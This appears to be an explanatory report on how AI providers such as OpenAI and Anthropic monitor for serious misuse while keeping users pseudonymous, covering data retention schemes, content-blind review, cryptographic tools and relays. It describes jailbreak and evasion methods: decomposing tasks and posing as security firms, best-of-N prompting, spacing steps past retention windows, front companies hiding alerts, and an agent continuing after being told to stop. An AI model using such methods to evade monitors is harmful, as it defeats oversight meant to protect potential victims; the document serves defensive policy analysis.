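# Monitoring AI use for serious misuse while keeping users pseudonymous: who can be unmasked, when and by whom

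## What AI providers can see and what unmasking a user means

Companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use software and human reviewers to monitor for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons work and planned violence. This monitoring does not always require the user's name. A provider may know someone only by a pseudonym, a stable label that links the person's activity together without linking it directly to the person. Unmasking, or de-anonymisation, means connecting a pseudonym or an anonymous action to a real person by any means. How well a provider can catch misuse while its users stay pseudonymous depends first on what it can see, which varies a good deal with how people reach the system.

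In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage operation running largely through its coding tool, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators had split the work into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate, and had told the model that they worked for security firms doing defensive testing. Real security firms send similar requests. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic's investigators mapped the campaign, which had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful. They banned accounts as they identified them and alerted the authorities. They attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002, and published no individual's name.

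### The path of a request

Requests to ChatGPT are encrypted in transit, so a user's internet provider can see that a device is talking to OpenAI but not what it is sending. The request is decrypted when it reaches OpenAI or slightly before. Business software reaches OpenAI's models through an API (application programming interface), and when it uses OpenAI's US or European regional addresses, the network company Cloudflare decrypts the traffic for OpenAI inside the chosen region. In an ordinary deployment, the model and the automated checks that run beside it both need the text in readable form. This does not necessarily mean that the AI provider's staff read the text or that the provider keeps a copy.

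Along with the text of conversations, OpenAI collects a consumer's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history, according to its *US privacy policy*, updated in September 2026. It also collects the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), browser type, device identifiers and times of use. Outside firms receive some of this data, including hosting companies, payment processors and firms that verify age or identity.

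Some of these details identify a user more reliably than others. A user can invent a name at sign-up. A card payment can be traced to a bank, which has usually checked its customer's identity. An IP address can be traced to an internet provider, which can often work out which household or office was using it, but not which person. A user who connects through a relay service hides the household or office too.

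### Consumers, business customers and their end users

The person with a consumer account is the easiest to unmask, because OpenAI holds the conversations and the account details together.

When the customer is a business, the provider can identify the company from its contract and billing record, but may know little about which employee wrote a given prompt. The employer often knows more. For example, administrators of a ChatGPT Enterprise account can read what their staff type into it.

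A provider has the least direct contact with the end users of its business customers, such as a pupil using a tutoring app that runs on OpenAI's models. The app's owner sends the pupil's question under its own account, usually from its own server. OpenAI receives the text and knows which customer sent it, but may not know who typed it.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a string unique to each end user, which the customer makes by hashing a username or email address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same code, and the code is impractical to reverse. OpenAI can therefore see that one person sent forty requests without learning who it was, while the customer can look the person up. The protection is weaker if a customer hashes bare email addresses, because anyone with a list of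 addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* extends the arrangement to a gateway, a service that sits between apps and models, and covers Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI.

When a customer gives OpenAI identifiers for its end users, those identifiers already work as pseudonyms, and the customer holds the means of unmasking them. OpenAI can act on an identifier alone. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which apply to API models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, a single end user can lose access after enough suspicious activity, human review and warnings. If the customer supplies no identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access instead. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a high-confidence violation leads to a complete block on the identifier, but for the penalty to last, the customer has to stop the blocked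 person from opening a new account.

### What the provider keeps

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for most uses of its API. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or a third party from harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmless or suspicious.

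Customers with OpenAI's approval can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI commits not to store their prompts and responses after processing them. A looser option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps that content out of the monitoring logs but lets some features store it when they need it to work. Under either option, the customer takes on responsibility for its users' conduct, and OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. OpenAI also still has the customer's name and billing record, since these options cover only content.

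Consumer conversations are generally kept longer. OpenAI keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days, again with exceptions for safety and legal reasons. It may also keep content from banned accounts. Other providers' terms may differ.

Misuse is harder to detect when a provider retains no data. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its first safety systems for zero data retention judged each interaction separately. Some serious risks show only across several interactions. The company has since been introducing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find such patterns without showing staff the text.

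### From flag to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how ChatGPT is usually monitored. Classifiers, blocklists and other automated tools flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers then read it in context, considering the surrounding conversation and patterns over time. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI disables the account and tries to find and ban the user's other accounts. It investigates a small number of cases more deeply, and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

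A provider could take every one of these steps with or without a name.

| Step | Without a name | With a name |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Software scores the text of one request, or of many requests under one label | Software also compares account details, such as a payment card seen before |
| Human review | A reviewer reads the conversation with the account details hidden | The reviewer can see whose account it is |
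| Ban | The provider blocks an account or identifier | The provider also looks for the person's other accounts |
| Police referral | The provider passes on the text and a lead, such as an IP address or the business customer's contact details | The provider passes on the name |

Bans are by far the most common outcome for which there are figures. Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025. About 35,000 users appealed, and roughly 1,000 won. Referrals to law enforcement appear to be much rarer. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter or for the number of users or conversations behind the total, so it is hard to know whether 200 is a lot. In one case that Rijo recounts from press reports, OpenAI passed information about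 a user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. By the time police arrested a man, who denies guilt, at least three organisations had handled information about him.

The attack at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, showed the limits of banning an account. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that an automated system had flagged the perpetrator's ChatGPT account in 2025. Human reviewers looked at the account and OpenAI banned it that June, but did not tell the police because the reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning. The perpetrator also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the perpetrator's name became public, despite having a system for catching banned users who return.

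### Reading, linking and identifying

People discussing surveillance often conflate four acts. Reading content means looking at what a user wrote. Linking sessions means establishing that the same user was behind two of them. Identifying an account means finding which account sent a given text. Identifying a person means finding the human being behind the account, and only this fourth act is unmasking.

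In practice, a provider can read requests without linking them, as when a classifier assesses each one and keeps no record of it. A safety identifier lets a provider link, count and time requests without anyone reading the text. OpenAI had read content from the first Tumbler Ridge account but failed to link that account to the second. Once a provider has identified a typical consumer account, it can identify the person with a single database lookup, provided the account details are genuine.

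American investigators have used warrants both to try to identify an unknown AI user and to seek the prompts of a known suspect. Stanford CIS (2025), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford, examined the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. Investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites, who had described specific ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent. In a later case, the FBI served a warrant on xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, for the prompts of a suspect it had already identified, so it could specify the account (Stanford CIS, 2026). Lawyers call a warrant of the first kind, which uses prompts to find a person, a reverse warrant. It is more troubling for pseudonymous users because the search may also include anyone who wrote something similar.

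The law treats account records and conversations differently. Under OpenAI's policy, in force since January (OpenAI, 2026), American authorities need at least a subpoena or its equivalent for non-content data, such as the subscriber's name, and a warrant or its equivalent for prompts and responses. OpenAI may disclose either without such process in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 government requests for non-content data and 75 for content, while Anthropic received 20 for non-content data and 2 for content. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 non-content requests and 146 content requests for the first half of 2026. Unmasking through legal process is plainly routine by now, although not all of these requests will have been attempts to learn a name.

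### Two demands that pull apart

Providers need to link requests to detect misuse. Anthropic's investigators could recognise the 2025 campaign because they were able to compare many unremarkable requests. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that defences against attacks that split a harmful task into separate requests depend on how well a monitor can group those requests. None of the ten defences they tested stopped the attacks without refusing too many legitimate users.

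Protecting users' privacy requires keeping each user's activity separate from their name and their sessions separate from each other. The second property is called unlinkability, and it means that an observer cannot tell whether two actions came from the same user. It matters because a long enough record of someone's questions may identify them even with no name attached.

A pseudonym is a compromise that provides the first kind of separation but not the second. How well it works depends on details such as how long a label lasts and how many labels one person can obtain. A label that changes daily protects the user better than a permanent one, but it also hides slow preparation for an attack, which a permanent label would help reveal. Neither helps much against someone who can obtain fifty labels.

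### The tools

Designs that try to satisfy both demands draw on a handful of techniques, most of them cryptographic.

Public-key encryption uses two matching keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. A user could encrypt her identity with an outside body's public key and attach the result to every request. The provider would receive the encrypted identity but couldn't read it. Because modern encryption adds fresh randomness each time, two encryptions of the same name look unrelated. Recovering the identity is called opening, and whoever holds the private key is the opener.

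A digital signature is made with a private key and checked with the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. A provider can sign a credential confirming that somebody has an account in good standing. A user's own signature can guard against framing, which means making an innocent user appear to have done something that someone else did, as long as nobody has stolen the signing key.

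Sealing an identity is of little use if the user can seal a false one. A zero-knowledge proof addresses this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The user can prove that she holds a credential signed by the provider, without showing which one, and that the sealed identity matches that credential.

Secret sharing divides a secret, such as the opener's private key, among several holders. Suppose the secret is the number 42 and any three of five people should be able to recover it. In the standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, a dealer picks a random curve of the form *f(x)* = 42 + *ax* + *bx*², here with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, and gives each person one point on it:

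- *f*(1) = 47
- *f*(2) = 56
- *f*(3) = 69
- *f*(4) = 86
- *f*(5) = 107

Three points determine a curve of this form, so any three holders can work out its value at zero. The first three would calculate 3 × 47 − 3 × 56 + 69 = 42. Infinitely many such curves pass through any two points. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing about the secret. Two corrupt holders cannot open anything by themselves, and if two holders refuse to take part or lose their shares, the other three can still proceed. In threshold opening, where a set number of key holders must cooperate, the holders don't need to assemble the key. Each can apply a share to the sealed identity, and the holders then combine the partial results.

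A trusted execution environment is a walled-off part of a computer's hardware, designed so that the computer's operator cannot read its contents. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program running inside, which a user's device can check before sending any data. A provider could run a model or a classifier there to keep its own staff from reading the text. The user would then have to trust the chip's maker and the program instead, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware.

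## Detecting misuse without staff reading conversations

Content-blind review means checking conversations for misuse without showing the provider's staff what anyone wrote. Software scans the text, and staff receive only a safety signal, which is a short alert containing, for example, a category and a severity. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each designed such a system for business customers.

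Descriptions of these systems often treat three separate promises as one: that the provider's staff cannot read the text, that the provider's software cannot read it, and that nobody stores it. A provider can keep any one of them and break the others. If a classifier scores each message and then discards it, no text is stored, but the software has still read every message. An encrypted archive that only software can open keeps staff from reading the text, but a thief could still copy the archive or a court could demand it.

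The promise that software won't read conversations is the hardest to keep. As the newsletter article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out, a company's software has to decrypt text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on text that stays encrypted, but it is far too slow to run a frontier model. In practice, providers' promises concern staff and storage.

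OpenAI's developer documentation lists several small exceptions to its promise of zero data retention. Prompt caching, which saves work when many requests begin with the same text, may leave encrypted intermediate data on a machine for up to 24 hours. If a customer's AI agent sends data to an outside tool, the tool's owner applies its own retention rules. These exceptions matter more for secrecy than for monitoring, because none gives OpenAI a record it could search for patterns.

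### Why single requests are not enough

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave in a press briefing. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Administrators ask all of these questions in their ordinary work, so a classifier that processes only one of them has little basis for flagging it.

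Losing the context of a user's other requests can make an attack much harder to detect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is preparing an attack, and that a user makes six requests, each four times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. Software that sees only one of the requests can raise the probability of an attack to only about 1 in 2,500. Software that sees all six can multiply the odds by four six times, which raises the probability to about 29%, though the user is still probably honest. The true figure would usually be lower, because the calculation treats the six clues as independent and real clues seldom are.

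Some attacks depend on repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic gives as a reason for keeping records, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A filter that checks each attempt separately would block nearly all of them but would not detect that they came from the same account.

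Stolen credentials pose a similar problem. A thief who takes a company's API key can send requests that look just like the company's own, but a change in behaviour over days or weeks reveals the theft. OpenAI adds the case of an AI agent that carries on with a task after the user has told it to stop, in which the user may have done nothing wrong.

A system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time, according to Sanchit Vir Gogia, a Greyhound Research analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In principle, a provider could store only scores, such as a running count of suspicious requests for each safety identifier. But Houze's first question would have scored near zero when the user asked it. It becomes relevant only in light of the second, and software can reassess it then only if the provider has kept the original text or a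 good summary of it. Gogia thought the two companies disagreed about how much raw content a provider needs in addition to the signals.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required every prompt and output from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule to Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 (the same underlying model with extra safeguards) and later models of similar ability. The change affected only organisations that had zero data retention, because Anthropic already kept everyone else's conversations, including those of consumers.

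The rule covers all traffic. Anthropic holds the records of customers who buy access from it directly. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the records stay in that provider's cloud. Eligible organisations can add encryption keys that they manage themselves.

Automated systems search the retained text for patterns of misuse. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the text, but if the software flags something, one of a small set of approved reviewers may read it. The system records the access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged text after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep something longer. It can keep flagged material for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

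This is content-blind review for most conversations and ordinary human review for the flagged ones. Human review benefits everyone concerned, including a customer the software has wrongly flagged, because a person can read the text and see that the alarm was false. It also exposed confidential work to Anthropic's judgement of what counts as harmful, and many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on those terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, also chose not to run its verified tests of the model because doing so would have exposed its private test questions.

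In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". There is a strong argument for keeping records, but a weaker one for choosing 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic spoke of needing data for a meaningful period but did not try to show that 30 days was the right one. An attacker could get around a 30-day limit by leaving five weeks between steps.

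### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026, presenting it as a way to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. It promised a technical white paper and a first rollout for September.

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by Convective, a consultancy that worked through OpenAI's implementation guide, gives the fullest public description of the mechanism outside OpenAI. When a safety classifier refers an interaction for closer examination, or a sampling policy picks one, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage, on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure, to expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy.

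The next safeguard is customer-managed keys, which the wording implies are optional. If a customer turns them on, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. Presumably the automated checks can then read a record only while the customer's key service allows it, so the customer could see and stop each use of its key.

When the software finds a worrying pattern across related interactions, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff receive only its category and severity. The staff decide from those whether to take action against the account, without seeing the text of the interactions. The customer investigates with its own records and may send some of them to OpenAI to appeal or explain.

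The customer therefore now keeps the 30-day record, and anyone who described the service to a company's lawyers as "zero retention" may need to explain this to them. Gogia similarly observed that the provider holds the alert but the customer now has to investigate it.

Selecting which requests to keep is a possible weak point. Anthropic's rule keeps everything, so even a pattern of only innocent-looking requests is in the record. OpenAI's system, as Convective describes it, keeps what a classifier has referred and a sample of the rest. If an attack consisted of six requests, the classifier referred none of them, and the system sampled one request in twenty, the chance of catching three or more would be about 1 in 450. A large campaign would be easier to detect, since a one-in-twenty sample of 10,000 requests still contains about 500. Sampling should therefore work much better against sustained,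 automated operations like the one Anthropic found in 2025 than against a careful person with a few questions.

The rollout seems to be well under way. According to Convective, it began on 22 September, with API customers joining in phases. OpenAI's documentation now lists zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as a setting for approved customers, who must provide the storage. It refers readers to an appendix of the white paper.

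#### Private Retention, Safety Retention and abuse images

OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models after notifying them in writing. It has two replacements, which differ in the respect most important here.

Under Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", the company keeps customer content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Automated systems can examine the logs, but staff cannot review them unless the law requires it. For at least one service, OpenAI's Decisions API, the logs may contain flagged content and a sample of requests. In August OpenAI said it was developing its own storage with customer-controlled keys. It is unclear whether every Private Retention customer gets that protection. If OpenAI held the keys, only its internal rules would stop staff from reading the logs.

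Safety Retention goes further by letting OpenAI keep any content its classifiers mark as a possible violation and letting its staff read that content. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". So its promise that staff will not read a customer's text holds only until the company has a strong enough reason to suspect that customer.

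All of these arrangements keep an exception for suspected child sexual abuse images, which American law requires OpenAI to report. The exception is narrow because it covers images, not conversations generally. However, a reviewer has to look at an image to check whether the classifier was right, so reviewers will also see innocent pictures that were flagged by mistake.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

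Anthropic changed its approach within three months of introducing its rule. Bloomberg reported the new plan on 20 August, the day after OpenAI's preview, and Anthropic announced it on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including large banks, hospitals and law firms. These customers generally accepted that somebody should review suspicious activity but objected to the reviewer being an outsider, often because regulations restrict who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports.

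Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, activity data can be stored in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons. Flags go to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic has not said how long the window is, although the newsletter comparison predicted that the 30-day requirement would carry over.

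Customers choose each part separately, so one may store its own logs without managing the keys. Fully automated review is also optional, and a customer that does not select it presumably remains subject to Anthropic's approved reviewers. Help Net Security wrote that nobody at Anthropic reads the flags. That is true for customers that have opted in to fully automated review, but may not be for others.

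It is not entirely clear whose computers read the conversations. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as automated systems "we provide to you", which could mean software running in the customer's cloud. Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, said the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic "operates the detection". These statements can both be true, but they are not exact enough to establish whether text ever leaves the customer's own account.

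Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in the autumn. Its access form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased rollout to eligible customers. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic therefore suspended record-keeping for some of its largest customers a few weeks after calling it essential. This may be a reasonable risk with a regulated bank for a few months, but it suggests that commercial pressure can shift the boundary between privacy and monitoring fairly quickly.

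The arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Text it keeps | Where | What the provider's staff receive | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | All prompts and outputs | Anthropic, or the cloud company that supplies the model | The flag and, if needed, the text | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Interactions that a classifier refers, plus a sample | The customer's storage | Category and severity | The customer |
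| Private Retention | Encrypted monitoring logs | OpenAI | A safety signal | No OpenAI staff, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers mark as a possible violation | OpenAI | The flag and the text | OpenAI reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | A rolling window of traffic | The customer's storage | Not specified at launch | The customer |

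### Checking the promise

A customer can verify part of this itself. It can see the encrypted records in its storage, and a cloud key service normally logs each use of a key. But the live request still passes through the provider's servers in readable form, because the model has to process it, and holding the stored copy doesn't show the customer who could have read the text there. Gogia thought the architecture was entirely workable and verification was the hard part. When the newsletter comparison appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria its software uses to classify something as a cyberattack.

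Trusted execution environments, the walled-off hardware described earlier, could narrow this gap. If the model and the misuse classifier both ran inside one, software would still read the text, but the operator's staff would face a technical barrier as well as a company rule. If outsiders could inspect the program's code, the hardware's signed statement would also let users check that the program released only a category and a severity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned such hardware when it announced its system.

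WhatsApp has built something close to this for AI features such as message summaries. Its Private Processing system runs models in trusted execution environments, which should prevent WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, from reading the messages. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system and found serious flaws, which Meta had to fix. In one case, the hardware measured the software at start-up and signed a statement about it, as intended, but the system then loaded further settings from a file that the engineers had left out of the measurement. A malicious insider could have used that file to run their own code while users' devices still received a valid statement. Such an audit gives some reassurance about the version examined, but unexamined versions may have serious flaws too.

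### Looking at crowds instead of people

Providers can also study conversations in aggregate. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. A model then describes each group. Clio discards groups below a minimum size, and another automated check looks for any remaining private information. An analyst can see that many people are asking about tax forms, for example, without opening anyone's chat. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken its rules.

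Clio's protections are sensible but have no mathematical guarantee. *Cliopatra* (2026) describes an attack in which someone writes conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them together. The attacker then reads the group's description for details that could have come only from the target. In tests on invented medical conversations, an attacker who knew a person's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the medical history in about four out of ten cases.

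Researchers at Google had already proposed a stricter design in *Urania* (2025), which uses differential privacy. This is a formal limit on how much one record can influence what an analyst sees. In its simplest form, a system *M* satisfies it if, for any two sets of conversations *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for any set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

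The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. The system achieves this by adding random noise to its counts and choices.

That guarantee would weaken an attack like *Cliopatra*, but it also makes the method useless for finding a lone attacker, because any single conversation, even a dangerous one, has little effect on the output. Aggregate analysis can show a provider that a new kind of misuse is spreading, but to act on the accounts involved, the provider needs another system that can still tell them apart.

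### When the customer is the wrongdoer

The new designs send the evidence to the customer, which works well if the customer is honest. A bank whose API key has been stolen wants to know at once. An employer can look up which member of staff was signed in, and an app's owner can match a safety identifier to a user. In each case the customer is better placed to investigate than OpenAI or Anthropic, and has a strong reason to.

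The company itself could be the attacker. It might be a front for a criminal group, or a two-person firm in which the administrator who receives the alerts is also the person triggering them. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign posed as employees of security firms, so attackers could plausibly set up a false company next.

Private Safety Processing's main strength in the hard case is that OpenAI would still receive a category and a severity, and could suspend the account. But its staff couldn't check whether the software had misclassified the activity. An honest customer could clear up a mistake by sharing its records, while a dishonest one could refuse or share only the records that made it look good. Meanwhile, the attackers would have learned from the full alert that they had been detected, and perhaps which behaviour had triggered it.

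The stored records are of limited use. OpenAI requires customers to keep them for 30 days, but a company that controls its own storage can usually delete them. OpenAI's index would then point to missing files, which is suspicious but proves little. Police with a warrant would have to go to the suspect or the suspect's cloud company, and if the customer manages the encryption keys, they might get only encrypted files.

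Safety Retention appears to be OpenAI's way of handling a customer it has come to distrust, since it allows staff to read flagged text. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in advance, which would prompt anyone planning an attack to leave. It also covers only prompts sent after it takes effect, because OpenAI did not keep the earlier ones.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is harder to judge because Anthropic did not say at launch whether it would receive any signal of its own, or what it would do if a customer ignored a serious flag. One customer that Anthropic quotes was pleased to have control of "what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected". A hospital could reasonably want that control, but a front company would want it too. If no signal reaches Anthropic, monitoring across sessions would not stop a complicit customer. The models' built-in refusals would still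 apply, because the storage and review options do not change the models' behavior.

Vetting reduces the danger. Both companies restrict their schemes to eligible customers, and a large regulated bank is unlikely to be a front. Vetting protects less as eligibility widens to smaller and less familiar firms. Anthropic's original rule handles complicit customers best, because the customer doesn't control the text and a reviewer can read it without alerting anyone. But the reviewer can also read an innocent customer's text after a false alarm.

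Separate storage may also hide attacks spread over several organisations. Sun and colleagues' work on split tasks suggests that detecting such attacks depends heavily on grouping the pieces. If an attacker uses three companies' accounts, the record is split across three stores, each with its own keys. OpenAI could compare the categories and severities of the alerts, which might be enough to notice that something was wrong, but probably not to see how the parts fitted together.

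### Who the schemes leave out

OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for eligible enterprise and API customers, and Anthropic's scheme is also for enterprises. Axios reports that people on OpenAI's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans keep their existing settings. Consumers, whom a provider can unmask most easily, therefore remain under the ordinary system, in which staff may read a flagged chat.

None of these schemes unmasks individuals or sets conditions for doing so. An alert refers to activity under a customer's account, and OpenAI and Anthropic know who the customer is. That account may cover 50,000 employees or a million users of an app. Cognition, which makes AI software engineers, said of Anthropic's scheme that "customer data and identities never leave our side". An individual's pseudonymity therefore depends largely on the customer, which can usually connect the flagged activity to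 a name in its own sign-in records. Neither company's scheme specifies how strong the evidence must be before the customer identifies someone.

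## Pseudonyms and what a user's own words reveal

A safety identifier keeps a user's name from the AI provider, but the provider's software still reads what the user types, and people type a great deal about their jobs, families and health. A user can therefore be identified even if nobody looks up the name behind the pseudonym.

Many privacy engineers use definitions that Andreas Pfitzmann and Marit Hansen developed during the 2000s. To see how these definitions differ, suppose that Marta, a vet in a small town, asks a chatbot about a ketamine dose for a horse on Monday, child custody on Wednesday, and resigning from the town's only veterinary practice on Friday.

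Anonymity means that an observer cannot pick out the person who did something from the group of people who might have done it. That group is called the anonymity set. If the chatbot has 5,000 users and the provider cannot tell which of them asked about ketamine, Marta is anonymous among 5,000. If the provider reasons that only a vet would ask, and 30 of the users are vets, she is anonymous among 30.

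Pseudonymity means acting under a label instead of a name. For example, the provider can see that the same user, 7f3a, asked three questions, but not that 7f3a is Marta. A label counts as a pseudonym even if it is easy to trace.

Unlinkability concerns two or more actions. Marta's Monday and Friday questions are unlinkable to the provider if its observations leave it no better able to judge whether one person asked both:

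Pr[same user | everything observed] = Pr[same user]

Cryptographers usually use a slightly weaker test, in which an observer sees two actions and must say whether one user or two produced them. A scheme passes if no observer with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing at random. The proofs normally cover the labels and credentials attached to a message, but not its wording. Marta's provider could therefore run a perfectly unlinkable credential system and still guess from the wording that Monday's vet and Friday's vet are the same person.

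### How long a label should last

A permanent pseudonym lets a monitor link all of a user's sessions. Using a new pseudonym for every session prevents the monitor from linking them, whether the user is honest or an attacker.

Several published systems can give the same person a different pseudonym on each service. Under OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, the company that vouches for a user can give each website a different code for that person, so two websites cannot match their records by comparing codes. Germany's electronic identity card can also produce a different pseudonym for each service. Plausible, a web analytics company, counts visitors using labels that differ by website and change every day.

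One way to make such labels is to hash several things together:

label = *H*(*k*, user, service, date)

Here *k* is a secret key, and changing any of the inputs produces a label that looks unrelated. Leaving out the date makes the label permanent within one service. Anyone who has *k* and a list of users can recompute all the labels and link them again, so somebody has to guard or delete the key. Plausible deletes the random value it uses each day.

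A business customer could create daily pseudonyms by adding the date to the input it hashes to make safety identifiers. But if OpenAI blocked one of those identifiers, the block would stop working at midnight, when the user's identifier changed.

Monitoring can become much less effective. Suppose the attacker in the earlier rough calculation makes the six requests over three days, two a day, each in its own session. In the per-service case, suppose the attacker splits them equally between two providers.

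| Pseudonym | Requests a monitor can join up | Probability of an attack, given those requests |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 6 | 29% |
| Different for each service | 3 | About 1 in 160 |
| Changes every day | 2 | About 1 in 630 |
| New for every session | 1 | About 1 in 2,500 |

The drop is steep because the clues multiply each other's strength as evidence. If a monitor can link only a third of the requests, its case against the attacker is much less than a third as strong.

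### Services that relay prompts

Some users would prefer the provider to have no label for them at all. They can use a relay, a service that removes the user's IP address and other identifying details from prompts, then sends them to an AI provider under its own account. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) compares relays to a VPN for prompts and lists Brave Leo, DuckAI and VeniceAI among the commercial ones. Some relays let users buy credit anonymously.

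The provider still receives the full text of each prompt, along with the relay's account details and the choice of model. It also sees when each prompt arrives, although a relay can add delays to obscure when the user sent it. A chatbot normally needs the earlier messages in a conversation to continue it, so the provider can usually link the messages within one conversation. At best, a relay prevents the provider from linking separate conversations.

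An ordinary relay can see both the user's IP address and the text, so users have to trust the relay instead of the AI provider. Pham and colleagues note that users have no formal proof that the relay handles their prompts properly. Oblivious HTTP, an internet protocol published in 2024, reduces this problem by using two servers. One sees the user's address but only encrypted text, while the other sees the text but not the address. The two would have to collude to link the address to the text.

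An AI provider sees a relay as a business customer with many unknown end users. If the relay supplies no identifiers, one user's misuse could lead the provider to cut off all of them.

### Recognising a user in new conversations

Pham and colleagues tested how well a relay protects people whose writing the provider already knows. They assembled more than 175,000 real conversations, nearly all from WildChat, a collection of chats with OpenAI's models. About 4,000 came from SWE-Chat, in which 146 developers worked with AI coding agents. Both collections had already been filtered for personal information, and the researchers also removed file paths, web addresses and GitHub usernames from SWE-Chat.

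The test simulated users with named accounts all switching to a relay on the same day. The researchers treated the most recent quarter of the conversations as anonymous and the earlier ones as the provider's named records. Software then tried to match each anonymous conversation to its author's records by similarity. Some of the anonymous users had no earlier records, and the software was supposed to leave them unmatched.

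When set so that it mistook no more than 10% of strangers for known users, the software correctly matched at least one conversation for about 50–75% of the known SWE-Chat users, compared with less than 5% by random guessing. For the known WildChat users, the figure was up to about 10%, compared with at most 1% by random guessing.

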